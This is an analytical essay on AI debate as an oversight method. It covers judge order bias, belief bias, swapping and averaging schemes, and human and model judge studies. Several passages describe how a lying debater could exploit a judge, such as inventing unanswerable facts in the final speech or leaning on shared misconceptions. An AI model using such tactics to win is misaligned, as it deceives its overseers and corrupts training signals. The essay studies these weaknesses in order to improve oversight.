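Swapping the speeches in a transcript makes sense only if the debaters wrote simultaneously. If the speeches in a sequential debate were swapped, Bob's reply about the southern oceans would appear before Alice had mentioned Australia. The debate would have to be rerun with Bob opening, which would change the speeches as well as their order. Even when debaters write simultaneously, the swap is still needed to address order bias. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the debaters wrote simultaneously, but the small judges still strongly favoured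 whichever argument they read first.

### Why averaging keeps the truth ahead

Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) be the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. To keep the formulas short, we leave out length and noise and let d here be the truth signal minus any pull towards the false answer. The judge picks the true side with probability σ(d + b) when that side comes first and σ(d − b) when it comes second.

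The average of these two probabilities is above ½ exactly when d is positive, however large b is. To prove this, start from the condition that the average exceeds ½, which means

σ(d + b) + σ(d − b) > 1.

Since 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), this is the same as σ(d + b) > σ(b − d). The logistic function always increases, so the inequality holds exactly when d + b > b − d, which simplifies to d > 0.

Averaging over both orders therefore never turns a judge who leans towards the truth into one who rewards lies. It does weaken the reward for honesty. The truth's margin, 2p − 1 in the earlier payoff table, becomes

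σ(d + b) + σ(d − b) − 1 = sinh d / (cosh d + cosh b),

where sinh d = (eᵈ − e⁻ᵈ)/2 and cosh d = (eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ)/2. The numerator has the same sign as d, and the order bias appears only in the denominator. As b grows, the margin shrinks towards zero and the average accuracy towards 50%.

The table below shows this for a judge with d = 1. Its last two columns give the number of verdicts needed for the truth's margin to be two standard errors from zero, assuming the judge's random slips are independent across readings.

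| Order bias (b) | Accuracy, true side first | Accuracy, true side second | Average | Verdicts needed, random order | Verdicts needed, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 24 | 20 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 78 | 39 |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 390 | 96 |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 2,400 | 250 |

Gemma-3-4B, one of Carro's judges, comes close to the middle row. With a true general belief in its prompt, it was right in 94.8% of debates when the true side came first and 29.3% when it came second. In log-odds these are 2.90 and −0.88. Half their sum gives d ≈ 1.0, and half their difference gives the order bias, b ≈ 1.9. Averaged over the two orders, Gemma was right 62% of the time. A judge with the same d and no order bias would be right about 73% of the time. The order bias cuts the truth's margin (the share of right verdicts minus the share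 of wrong ones) from 0.47 to 0.24.

This is a rough reading, because both percentages pool about a hundred questions and the calculation treats d as the same on all of them. A judge with b = 2.6, d = 6 on a quarter of the questions and d = 0 on the rest would have pooled accuracies of 94.8% and 29.4%, almost exactly Gemma's. Removing its order bias would leave its average accuracy at 62%, because on three quarters of the questions it has no preference for the truth that the bias could mask. A judge with b = 3.3, d = 6 on 30% of questions and d = −0.8 on the others would also score about 95% and 29%, but debaters would do better to lie to it on most questions. The proof applies to each question separately, so a pooled average above ½ doesn't establish that honesty is the better strategy on every one.

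Averaging also doesn't help when d is negative. Without a belief in its prompt, Gemma scored 67.7% and 27.3%, an average of 47.5%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that removing the order bias would lower its accuracy slightly, to 47%.

A purely additive order bias wouldn't make lying advantageous, even if the order were fixed, because, like eloquence, it helps a debater equally whichever answer they defend. A fixed order does more harm when experimenters assign the sides. If the false side always speaks first and b is greater than d, the judge usually picks the false answer. Using those verdicts as labels, or rewarding the winning speeches, would then reinforce falsehoods.

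### One order, two orders or only agreement

A debater whose goal is its expected reward has the same incentive whether the judge reads one random order or both, but the reward is noisier with one order. When the order bias is strong, a single random order often decides the debate, and the reward is then mostly random. If the judge reads both orders, the same bias gives each side one verdict, and the debaters tie. Reading both orders cuts the number of verdicts needed to about half for the judge with b = 2 and to about a tenth for b = 4.

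Asking the judge repeatedly in the same order doesn't have this effect. Averaging eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues do, smooths out random slips, but a preference shared by all eight survives. Such preferences can be very consistent. *BayesJudge* (2026), a method for evaluating human and model judges, estimates each judge's order bias from swapped pairs. On a collection of text summaries, it counted 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them, the model chose the summary shown second both times, and in one it chose the summary shown first both times. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the corresponding counts were 68 and 38 out of 142.

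*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of averaging, balanced position calibration, for judges that give each response a score from 1 to 10. It scores each response in both positions and compares the averages. Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare answers to 80 questions by ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open model. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna won on 2 questions when its answer came first and on 66 when it came second, although the prompt told the judge not to let the order affect it.

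Averaging scores preserves information that averaging verdicts loses. If a response scores 9 against 6 when it comes first and 7 against 8 when it comes second, the two verdicts conflict, but the response still wins on average, 8 to 7. Averaging log-odds preserves this information too. If Gemma's two accuracies were instead the probabilities it gave the true answer in a single debate, averaging them would give 62%, while averaging their log-odds would cancel b exactly and give 73%. Averaging only works if the numbers reflect how strongly the judge leans. Carro's team could read log-odds directly from their open models when measuring beliefs, but Gemma's stated confidence stayed high even when Gemma was wrong, so it would be useless for this.

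Wang and colleagues tested how much balancing helps by comparing methods that use the same number of judgments. In every method the judge wrote an explanation before its scores, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three people. Six judgments in a randomly drawn order agreed with that opinion on 60.9% of questions for GPT-4 and 55.6% for ChatGPT. Three judgments in each order raised these figures to 62.5% and 58.7%. The test had only 80 questions, so these gains amount to between one and three questions and are only weak evidence for balancing. Asking for an explanation first helped more. For ChatGPT, it raised agreement from 44.4% to 52.6% even with a single judgment.

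A stricter rule keeps a verdict only if the judge reaches it in both orders. Suppose again that the judge's slips in the two readings are independent. The odds that both verdicts favour the truth rather than both favouring the lie are then the product of the odds in each order. Log-odds add, so their sum is

(d + b) + (d − b) = 2d.

The order bias does not affect the accuracy of the remaining verdicts. With Gemma's figures, 88% of these verdicts would be correct, but only 31% of debates would produce one. The stronger the order bias, the fewer verdicts remain.

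The effect of split verdicts depends on how they are used. If a split verdict gives each debater half a win, the reward equals the average of the two verdicts, so the incentive is no stronger than with averaging. If developers discard split verdicts when labelling data, the remaining labels come mostly from questions on which the judge strongly favours one answer, including some on which it strongly favours the false one.

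Treating split verdicts as ties can also make a judge look worse than it is. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this rule on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels, agreement with people rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. On about 200 comparisons from LLMBar, every judge's score fell, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

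LLMBar always has one better response, so a tie counts as an error, and the drop doesn't mean that the judges chose the worse response more often. If a split verdict counted as half right, a judge that never declares a tie itself would score exactly its average accuracy over the two orders. In debates with one true answer, a published score with swapping is hard to interpret unless the paper explains how it counts ties.

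Soumik measured almost no position bias in the same five models, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, yet the order of the responses changed many of their verdicts. He measured the bias with pairs of identical responses, and a judge that notices they are identical can declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used pairs that were similar but not identical, produced by asking GPT-3.5 the same question twice, and found a strong position bias in every judge tested. Those judges were older, so the two results don't conflict, but the second test is closer to a debate between two plausible answers.

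Reducing the bias can work better than cancelling it afterwards. When Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step and score five criteria, the share of ties under the swapping rule fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* also finds that larger models and longer reasoning reduce the bias. These changes take more computation per verdict, but unlike averaging they can restore some of the margin.

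One can also estimate the bias and subtract it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives each response a strength and sets the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal to the difference between their strengths. Statisticians have long added a term for the order of presentation, and *DIAL* (2026) uses this approach to combine verdicts from several model judges with a small number of human ones. With enough swapped comparisons, one could estimate that Gemma's underlying accuracy is nearer 73% than 62%. But the bias can't be subtracted from the verdict of a single debate, which is only a win or a loss. A single order term may also fit poorly, since order sensitivity varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Wang's team found that GPT-4's verdicts often flipped when its two scores were within a point of each other and were fairly stable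 when they differed by three or more.

Wang's team also sent the 20% of questions with the least consistent verdicts, 16 out of 80, to human annotators. This raised GPT-4's agreement with the annotators' majority opinion from 62.5% to 73.8%, or by nine questions. That majority opinion also defined the correct answer, so the annotators' judgments on the 16 questions automatically counted as correct, and GPT-4 must have been wrong on nine of them. It had also been wrong on 21 of the other 64. Checking the least consistent verdicts therefore helped find errors, but most errors were on questions with more consistent verdicts.

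### What remains after swapping

Swapping changes only the sign of the order term. In the summer debate, Bob's speech is 100 words longer than Alice's, so the judge's preference for length favours him in both orders. Soumik found that swapping has little effect on such preferences. He gave the judges pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and other formatting. Style bias towards the formatted version was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, on the scale from −1 to 1. Swapping with ties changed style bias by at most 0.06. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for four of the five models, so the models' preference wasn't just a response to better readability.

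Length bias also persisted, though its direction varied between judges. Llama 3.3-70B favoured responses padded with filler by 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones. Soumik recommends giving responses the same formatting before a judge compares them. This addresses the cause directly but can't equalise everything, since a confident tone may be inseparable from what the speaker claims.

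An experimenter can assign each style equally often to the true and the false side, as Liu and colleagues did, but a developer who runs debates for training cannot, because the debaters choose their own styles. Swapping the debaters' positions afterwards does not make the dishonest debater's speech less polished.

Errors about content are even more stable. With a false belief in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 was 7% accurate in one order and 9% in the other, so it was wrong in both orders on at least 83% of the questions. A rule that accepts only consistent verdicts would keep all of these mistakes.

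The additive model also fails if a speaking position helps liars more than honest debaters. A liar who speaks last can invent a fact that the opponent has no chance to deny. Take a judge with d = 0.8 and no preference for either position, and suppose an unanswered lie shifts the judge by 2.0 towards the liar. The honest debater wins 69% of the time when speaking last and 23% when the liar does. If a coin decides who speaks last, the honest debater wins 46% of the time, so randomising treats Alice and Bob equally but still favours the false answer.

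Simultaneous turns could make this worse. Both debaters then write a final speech that nobody answers, so the liar can use the trick in every debate instead of half of them. If the honest debater gains nothing comparable from its own last speech, the true answer has a 23% chance of winning in either order. Swapping the speeches would then show no order effect, because the advantage of the last word would have become a constant bias towards the false answer. A rule against new evidence in the final speeches, like the one Liu's team used for rebuttals, would remove some of the opportunity if someone enforced it.

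### When an order effect is a warning

Kovařík and Carey note that debaters who expect no reply can make bolder claims. This unfairness doesn't directly concern them, since designers can randomise the order or make the turns simultaneous. But they suggest measuring the advantage of speaking last before cancelling it, because that advantage can reveal that a debate isn't tracking the truth.

The argument uses the feature debate. In the earlier example, the judge's estimate ended at 0.3 or 0.5, depending on who spoke last. Suppose Alice answers 0.3 and Bob answers 0.5, which are both optimal. A debater's payoff is the distance between the opponent's answer and the final estimate, minus the distance between their own answer and that estimate. If Bob speaks last, the estimate ends at 0.5 and he gains 0.2. If Alice speaks last, the estimate ends at 0.3 and she gains 0.2. In general, when both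 answers are optimal, the last speaker gains the difference between them.

This gain can be as large as the distance between the two end values. Optimal debaters may answer either 0.3 or 0.5, and the truth is at least 0.1 away from at least one of them, so the worst-case error is at least half the distance between the end values. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order changes the payoffs significantly, the debate is "probably far from truth-promoting."

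In an extreme case, the debaters argue about whether an odd number of switches are on. There are more switches than they can reveal, and the judge is nearly certain that every unseen switch is off. Each time a debater reveals one that is on, the judge switches to the other answer with near certainty. If all the switches are on, whoever speaks last can choose the verdict. When the order is random, the true answer therefore wins half the time. Someone who saw only that average might think the judge was guessing on a hard question, but separate results for each order would show that the last speaker always won.

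Randomisation can therefore hide the warning unless the experimenter records the order of each debate and reports the results for each order separately. The absence of a warning also does not show that the judge is right. In the earlier question of whether ten switches are all on, the judge's estimate ends at one in 32 whoever speaks last, which is almost as wrong as it could be.

The result may not transfer directly to real judges, because the judge in a feature debate has no preference for any position. In that setting, the order effect comes entirely from what the debaters can do with the last word. Gemma read the same speeches in both orders, so its order effect comes from its own bias, and a large gap does not necessarily mean that liars exploit the last word. Two tests can estimate how much each cause contributes. Swapping the order of finished simultaneous speeches measures the judge's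 preference, while running sequential debates with each debater opening in turn measures that preference together with the advantage of replying.

### Swapping the debaters' roles

Role swapping balances advantages that belong to a debater. If Alice is more eloquent than Bob, having each defend both answers gives each answer the benefit of her eloquence once. It also balances what Khan and colleagues call self-enhancement bias, a model judge's tendency to favour its own text, which would help a debater that is a copy of the judge. Swapping requires a whole new debate because each debater needs new speeches for the other answer.

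Swapping the debaters' roles doesn't cancel an advantage they both have when defending the same answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. If Alice and Bob both believe that summer comes because the Earth is closer to the Sun, each will defend that answer better than the true one, so the false answer keeps its advantage when they swap.

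In proposer–critic debate, the debaters can't swap roles within a single debate, because the judge has to assess the proposer's solution. If the critic became the proposer, it would have to write its own solution, which might be right where the original was wrong, and that would be a second debate about a different solution. Showing the judge the criticism before the solution wouldn't help either, because the judge would read objections to steps it hadn't seen.

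Training one model in both roles, as Kenton's group did, ensures that neither debater has a permanent advantage, but any preference the judge has for the critic still counts against the solution, whichever copy wrote it. No opposite case favours the solution and averages out this bias, so the judge remains as harsh or lenient as before.

Designers can still swap the labels for "correct" and "incorrect", which cancels a preference for one letter. They can also let the critic speak last in half of the debates and give the proposer a closing reply in the other half. Kenton and colleagues tested both formats, but in separate experiments. Mixing them would balance the advantage of the last word if it is equally large for both roles. But the closing reply also gives the judge more information, and a preference for a fault-finding tone would remain. The team relied on a word limit to control the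 critic's length.

A more thorough change is to have two models each propose a solution and attack the other's. Both models then have the same role, and the judge can read the two sides in both orders. But the judge now decides which solution is better, not whether either is correct. If both solutions contain the same mistake, neither debater gains by pointing it out, because the objection would count equally against its own solution.

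## When do a judge's prior beliefs favour a false answer?

Showing the speeches in both orders, or having the debaters trade sides, doesn't change what the judge believed before the debate. In the summer debate, the judge's misconception about the Earth's distance from the Sun favours the false answer by c = 0.6 regardless of who speaks first or who argues which side. But a judge needs some prior beliefs to be useful. Alice's point about Australia works because the judge already has some idea that Christmas is hot there.

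### Using a belief once or twice

A Bayesian judge's prior beliefs ought to affect the verdict, and may also affect how strong an argument looks. When Bob says that the southern oceans delay the warming by half a year, a judge who knows that sea temperatures lag behind the Sun by only a month or two should give this claim little weight and trust Bob's other claims a little less. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues point out in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that psychologists traditionally contrasted logic with belief, and that probability-based theories of reasoning don't need this contrast.

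A judge can reason correctly in this way and still favour a false answer, because the judge's prior belief may be wrong. Such a judge is misinformed, and enough good arguments will overcome the false belief. The reasoning itself is faulty when the judge discounts an argument merely because its conclusion seems false, and then counts the same prior belief again when reaching a verdict.

Suppose that in each round of the summer debate, Alice's argument is worth 1.0 in log-odds to an impartial reader and Bob's is worth 0.7. A Bayesian judge who starts at −0.6 moves 0.3 towards the truth per round and favours it by the third. A judge who discounts Alice's arguments by 20% because they contradict the misconception moves only 0.1 per round and needs seven. If the discount is 40%, Alice's arguments are worth 0.6 against Bob's 0.7, and each round moves the judge away from the truth. A longer debate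 can therefore overcome a wrong starting belief, which sets the judge back only once, but it can worsen the effect of biased weighting, which recurs in every round.

Psychologists have several overlapping names for what the second judge does. Belief congruence is the tendency to find arguments stronger when they match one's existing beliefs, whatever the cause. Confirmation bias is broader and includes looking for evidence that supports those beliefs and remembering it better. In motivated reasoning, the person wants the conclusion to be true, perhaps because their political side holds it.

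### How people rate arguments they disagree with

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two supposed studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group found the results and procedures that confirmed its own belief more convincing, and reported holding that belief more strongly afterwards. Lord and colleagues argued that people accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, looked harder for refutations, and then judged those arguments weaker.

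Such ratings don't mean that mixed evidence usually makes people disagree more. In four further studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial bias in how people assessed essays on controversial issues, and some polarisation in the attitude changes people reported. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes: Is Polarization the Norm?* found that people rarely moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one after seeing mixed evidence. In the example above, most people would be nearer to the judge with the 20% discount than to the one with 40%.

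Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, compared how much prior belief and argument quality affect people's ratings of arguments. In three experiments, participants gave their opinion on eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and rated an argument for each. They rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but the largest effect of belief exceeded the largest effect of quality. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that it was about three times as large in the first experiment.

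The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each rated the version that matched their own politics higher. This rules out the explanation that one side had better material, but it doesn't prove irrationality, because someone may have grounds to trust half of the sentences more than the other half.

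*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up in which 112 people rated their beliefs from −3 (extremely false) to +3 (extremely true) and argument quality from 1 to 6. Each step of belief added 0.20 to the quality rating, or 1.2 points across the full range, while a consistent argument scored 0.68 higher than a self-contradictory one. Suppose a debate judge rates arguments the same way and compares a consistent argument for the truth with a self-contradictory one for a falsehood. If the judge's belief is −1 for the truth and +1 for the falsehood, the consistent argument scores 0.28 higher. If the beliefs are −3 and +3, it scores 0.52 lower.

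Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that participants' prior beliefs changed the effect of argument quality, so better evidence seems to help about as much with opponents as with supporters. The additive model assumes this too. The result is encouraging for debate, because the honest side can respond to a hostile judge with better arguments. But these participants read one argument at a time, without a rebuttal, and the claims were matters of opinion.

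It is less clear whether the effect comes from a wish to believe certain answers. *Reasoning about climate change* compared two explanations. One is that people use deliberation to protect conclusions they like, and the other is that they only check whether a claim fits their other beliefs. It found no evidence that specifically favoured the first, and support for the second only with arguments against climate change. This matters because paying judges for accuracy could weaken a wish to believe something, but a judge who sincerely holds a false belief already expects the false answer to earn the money.

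### When opposite beliefs cancel

Order swapping cancels the order bias b because b changes sign when the order is swapped, but the pull c of the judge's prior belief has the same sign in both orders. Cancelling c in the same way would require a second judge with the opposite belief.

Suppose a share q of the available judges holds a misconception that pulls them towards the false answer by c, and the others hold the opposite belief, which pulls them towards the true answer by the same amount. A randomly drawn judge picks the truth with probability

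p = q·σ(d − c) + (1 − q)·σ(d + c).

If q is one half, this is the formula for a random speaking order with c in place of b, so the truth is more likely to win whenever d is positive. Belief bias is then truth-independent from the debaters' point of view, as long as they don't know which judge they will get. If they find out before choosing their answers, they can choose ones that fit that judge's belief. The table gives the truth's chance of winning when d = 0.8.

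| Strength of the beliefs (c) | 50% hold the misconception | 70% hold it | 90% hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 68% | 63% | 58% |
| **1.5** | 62% | 50% | 39% |
| **3.0** | 54% | 36% | 19% |

When judges' prior beliefs are weak, it hardly matters how common a misconception is, because the arguments outweigh it. With c = 1.5, the true answer falls behind once about 71% of judges hold the misconception. With c = 3, that threshold drops to about 54%, so the result mostly reflects what the judges already believed. Widely shared misconceptions, like the one about summer, are therefore more likely to make the false answer win, even though no individual judge is more biased.

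A developer who uses one model as the judge gets even less balance, because every copy of the model starts with the same beliefs. On each question, q is therefore effectively either 0 or 1.

Experimenters often recruit equal numbers of judges with true and false beliefs. This lets them study both groups but can make the average misleading. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 judged correctly after 93% of debates when its prompt contained a true general belief about the topic and after 8% when it contained a false one. The average is 51%, about what a judge would score by guessing. But a debater who faced only judges with the false belief would almost always do better by arguing for the false answer.

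### Do debates correct people?

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate with judges who held opposing views about COVID-19. From 650 Americans they chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges assessed claims, such as that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms, from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. They quoted sources over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time.

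| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainstream** | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| **Sceptical** | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| **All** | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 percentage points. The improvements given in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are measured against consultancy, and the second is not statistically significant. The first is so large mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges worse.

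The comparison with consultancy also has a weakness, because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman's team then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 7-point gain mostly avoids this problem because it compares people with themselves, though it may not hold for less careful judges.

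The 7 points are a net gain. Among mainstream judges, debate changed 15.5% of all verdicts from wrong to right and 8.6% from right to wrong, which means it corrected 43% of the initial mistakes and spoiled 13% of the initially correct answers. Mistakes were harder to correct when judges were more confident. Among all judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those who were at most 40% confident, but only 33% of those who were at least 70% confident.

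These judges often changed their minds when a single consultant argued against their initial answer. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, while those who began with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for a falsehood. In the debates, having an opponent argue for the correct answer seems to have protected judges from being talked out of it.

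However, the experiment is weaker evidence about misconceptions than its design suggests. Before the debates, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and mainstream judges 64.2%, so their views on the pandemic barely affected their answers. Many of the claims, such as one about whether men develop more antibodies than women, don't follow from either outlook. A sound general belief can even lead a judge to the wrong answer. Rahman's group give the example of someone who rightly believes that masks help and therefore doubts the true claim that homemade cloth masks protect less well than surgical ones.

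Carro and colleagues tied the questions more closely to judges' prior beliefs, as in the earlier example of supersonic airliners. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, it went from 51% to 49%.

The starting figure of 41.3% looks low, since participants in the study's other four conditions began at 50–52%. Part of the shortfall was probably bad luck, and people who are partly guessing tend to do better after an unlucky first attempt. In two of the other conditions, participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, although neither rise was significant after correcting for multiple tests. The three gains average about 10 points, which is closer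 to the 7 points in Rahman's study and probably a better estimate than 16.

Another condition tested whether a debate changes the general belief or just the answer to one question. After the debate, participants answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about 1970s policy on supersonic aircraft might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants were right 58% of the time, almost the same as when the question matched the debate. But the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is also compatible with guessing.

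Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that debate helps people more often than it misleads them, but weaker evidence that it can overcome a strong misconception. Rahman's participants had strong views, but these had little bearing on the questions. Carro's team deliberately chose topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Someone who has never thought about mirror life may start with the wrong idea but has little reason to defend it.

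### Do debates entrench models?

Carro's team assigned beliefs to model judges in the prompt. The table shows how often three of these judges chose the true statement when their assigned belief was false.

| Judge with a false belief | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 13% | 8% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 17% | 6% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 4% | 20% |

With a true belief, Claude's accuracy rose slightly, from 91% to 93%. The debate therefore moved Claude towards whatever its prompt said, as if it had counted the belief twice. The change from 13% to 8% is only about ten verdicts in two hundred, so the drop for GPT-5.2 is stronger evidence. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate after the debate even with a false belief, so debate entrenches beliefs in only some model judges.

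The fall in accuracy after debate may not be due to entrenchment. The prompt told the judge to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might treat these instructions as conflicting, and that some of the results may reflect how it resolved the conflict. The debaters' instructions may have added to the effect, because they required each debater to argue in line with the true or the false general belief, to keep the two sides apart. A model playing someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed may not at first identify which statement about 1970s policy such a person would accept. During the debate, one debater spells out the connection. The model's accuracy would then fall even if the arguments had not strengthened any belief.

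Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when its assigned belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true. Half of the consultants argued unopposed against the assigned belief, whereas in a debate one debater always defended it, which helps a judge whose belief is true and harms one whose belief is false.

With three small open models, Carro's team used prompts and also adjusted the models' internal activations to make them behave like someone with the true or the false belief. In the set-ups that included activation changes, alone or combined with prompts, judges with a false belief stayed about as accurate as before, on average, while those with a true belief lost 16 to 19 percentage points. The judges failed to hold on to true beliefs, which is different from being entrenched in false ones. The small models also lost accuracy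 when they had no assigned belief, so prior beliefs don't fully explain their trouble with debates.

Rahman and colleagues got a very different result when they assigned beliefs to a judge. They gave GPT-4o personas based on their human participants, including each person's age, politics and answers to questions about COVID-19. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of debates correctly without a persona, 77.3% with a persona the debaters didn't know, and 78.5% with one they did. The results probably differ from Carro's because the personas' beliefs, like those of the real participants, seldom implied an answer to the question being debated.

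The personas also didn't make GPT-4o judge more like the people it imitated. It agreed with the human judges' verdicts on debates 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one. Experiments that replace biased people with models playing them may therefore be a poor guide to how those people would judge. A further test with climate claims used only model judges, and about 80% of the claims were true, so a judge could have scored well just by tending to answer "true".

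The results for people and models are hard to compare directly. The people held their own beliefs and mostly lacked the relevant facts, so a debate could teach them something. The models probably knew many of the facts already, and the prompt asked them to set that knowledge aside. Without an assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite significant. These results don't establish that people are more open-minded than models. Still, a developer who plans to use a model judge can't rely on the human results, since the same debates changed two capable models' accuracy in opposite directions.

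### When the judge trusts the AI

A judge may know nothing about a question but have an opinion about the AI. *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, studies people who know that a model is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of its two experiments, 192 people each answered four hard questions, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, before and after chatting with a GPT-3.5 model. The model's answer was right on three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model.

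Recchia's team found that people moved towards the model's answer by an average of 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. The midpoint, 1.16, can be read as deference, and half the gap, 0.36, as the ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A Bayesian who knew only that the model is right three times out of four should move by 1.10. The participants deferred about as much on average, although they didn't know the exact figure.

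Trusting a model because it is usually right is sensible, but it is still a poor basis for oversight. It works on average because the model is right on three quarters of the questions. On the other quarter, it pulls the judge towards the false answer, and those are the cases an overseer needs to catch. The pull is truth-correlated on each of those questions, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

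Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a very short debate. They moved less towards the model's own answer than the other participants did (1.07 against 1.60) and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but they did not improve significantly more overall. Reading an opposing argument seems to reduce deference to the model, which helps mainly when the model is wrong.

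The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The list didn't help, and accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it.

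Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and his co-authors suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims. A wrong answer can contain nine true statements and one false one, so checking a few at random will usually make the answer look better. Ten people who saw no AI answer were right 73% of the time, which suggests that seeing one did little to help the others.

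These results led Recchia's team to reanalyse the factual questions from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues and from a replication. The 2022 study had found that people who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. In the reanalysis, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right, so close questioning doesn't seem to explain the gains. A simpler explanation is that people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. People may also have had longer conversations about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But if the gains came from human knowledge that the model lacked, they will shrink as models learn more.

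The same trust could influence a debate unnoticed. Recchia and colleagues describe an "implicit consultancy effect", in which a judge knows or can guess what the model would answer and leans towards that answer before anyone has argued. The judge then adopts the model's misconceptions, which the debaters, as copies of that model, are likely to share.

### Debaters who share the judge's misconception

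Carro's 2025 study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, examined debaters' prior beliefs. To identify four models' beliefs, the researchers asked each subjective question five times and again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 of 300. The models debated these questions with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and all four won more often when defending what they believed.

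The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, when they had GPT-5 compare two arguments by the same model, one for the position that model believed and one against it, GPT-5 tended to find the argument against it clearer and more relevant. The models therefore won more often with arguments that another model considered worse. Carro's group suggest that defending a position one doesn't believe takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people.

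Another possible explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters. Language models learn from similar data and often have similar moral views. If Haiku already favoured the position that most debaters believed, that position would win more often even with weaker arguments. Haiku tended to choose the same answer to a question whoever defended it, and the researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. They didn't measure those beliefs, so their results don't show how much of the sincere debaters' success came from skill and how much from Haiku's agreement with them. Comparing questions on which Haiku agreed with the debaters with questions on which it didn't would help to separate the two effects.

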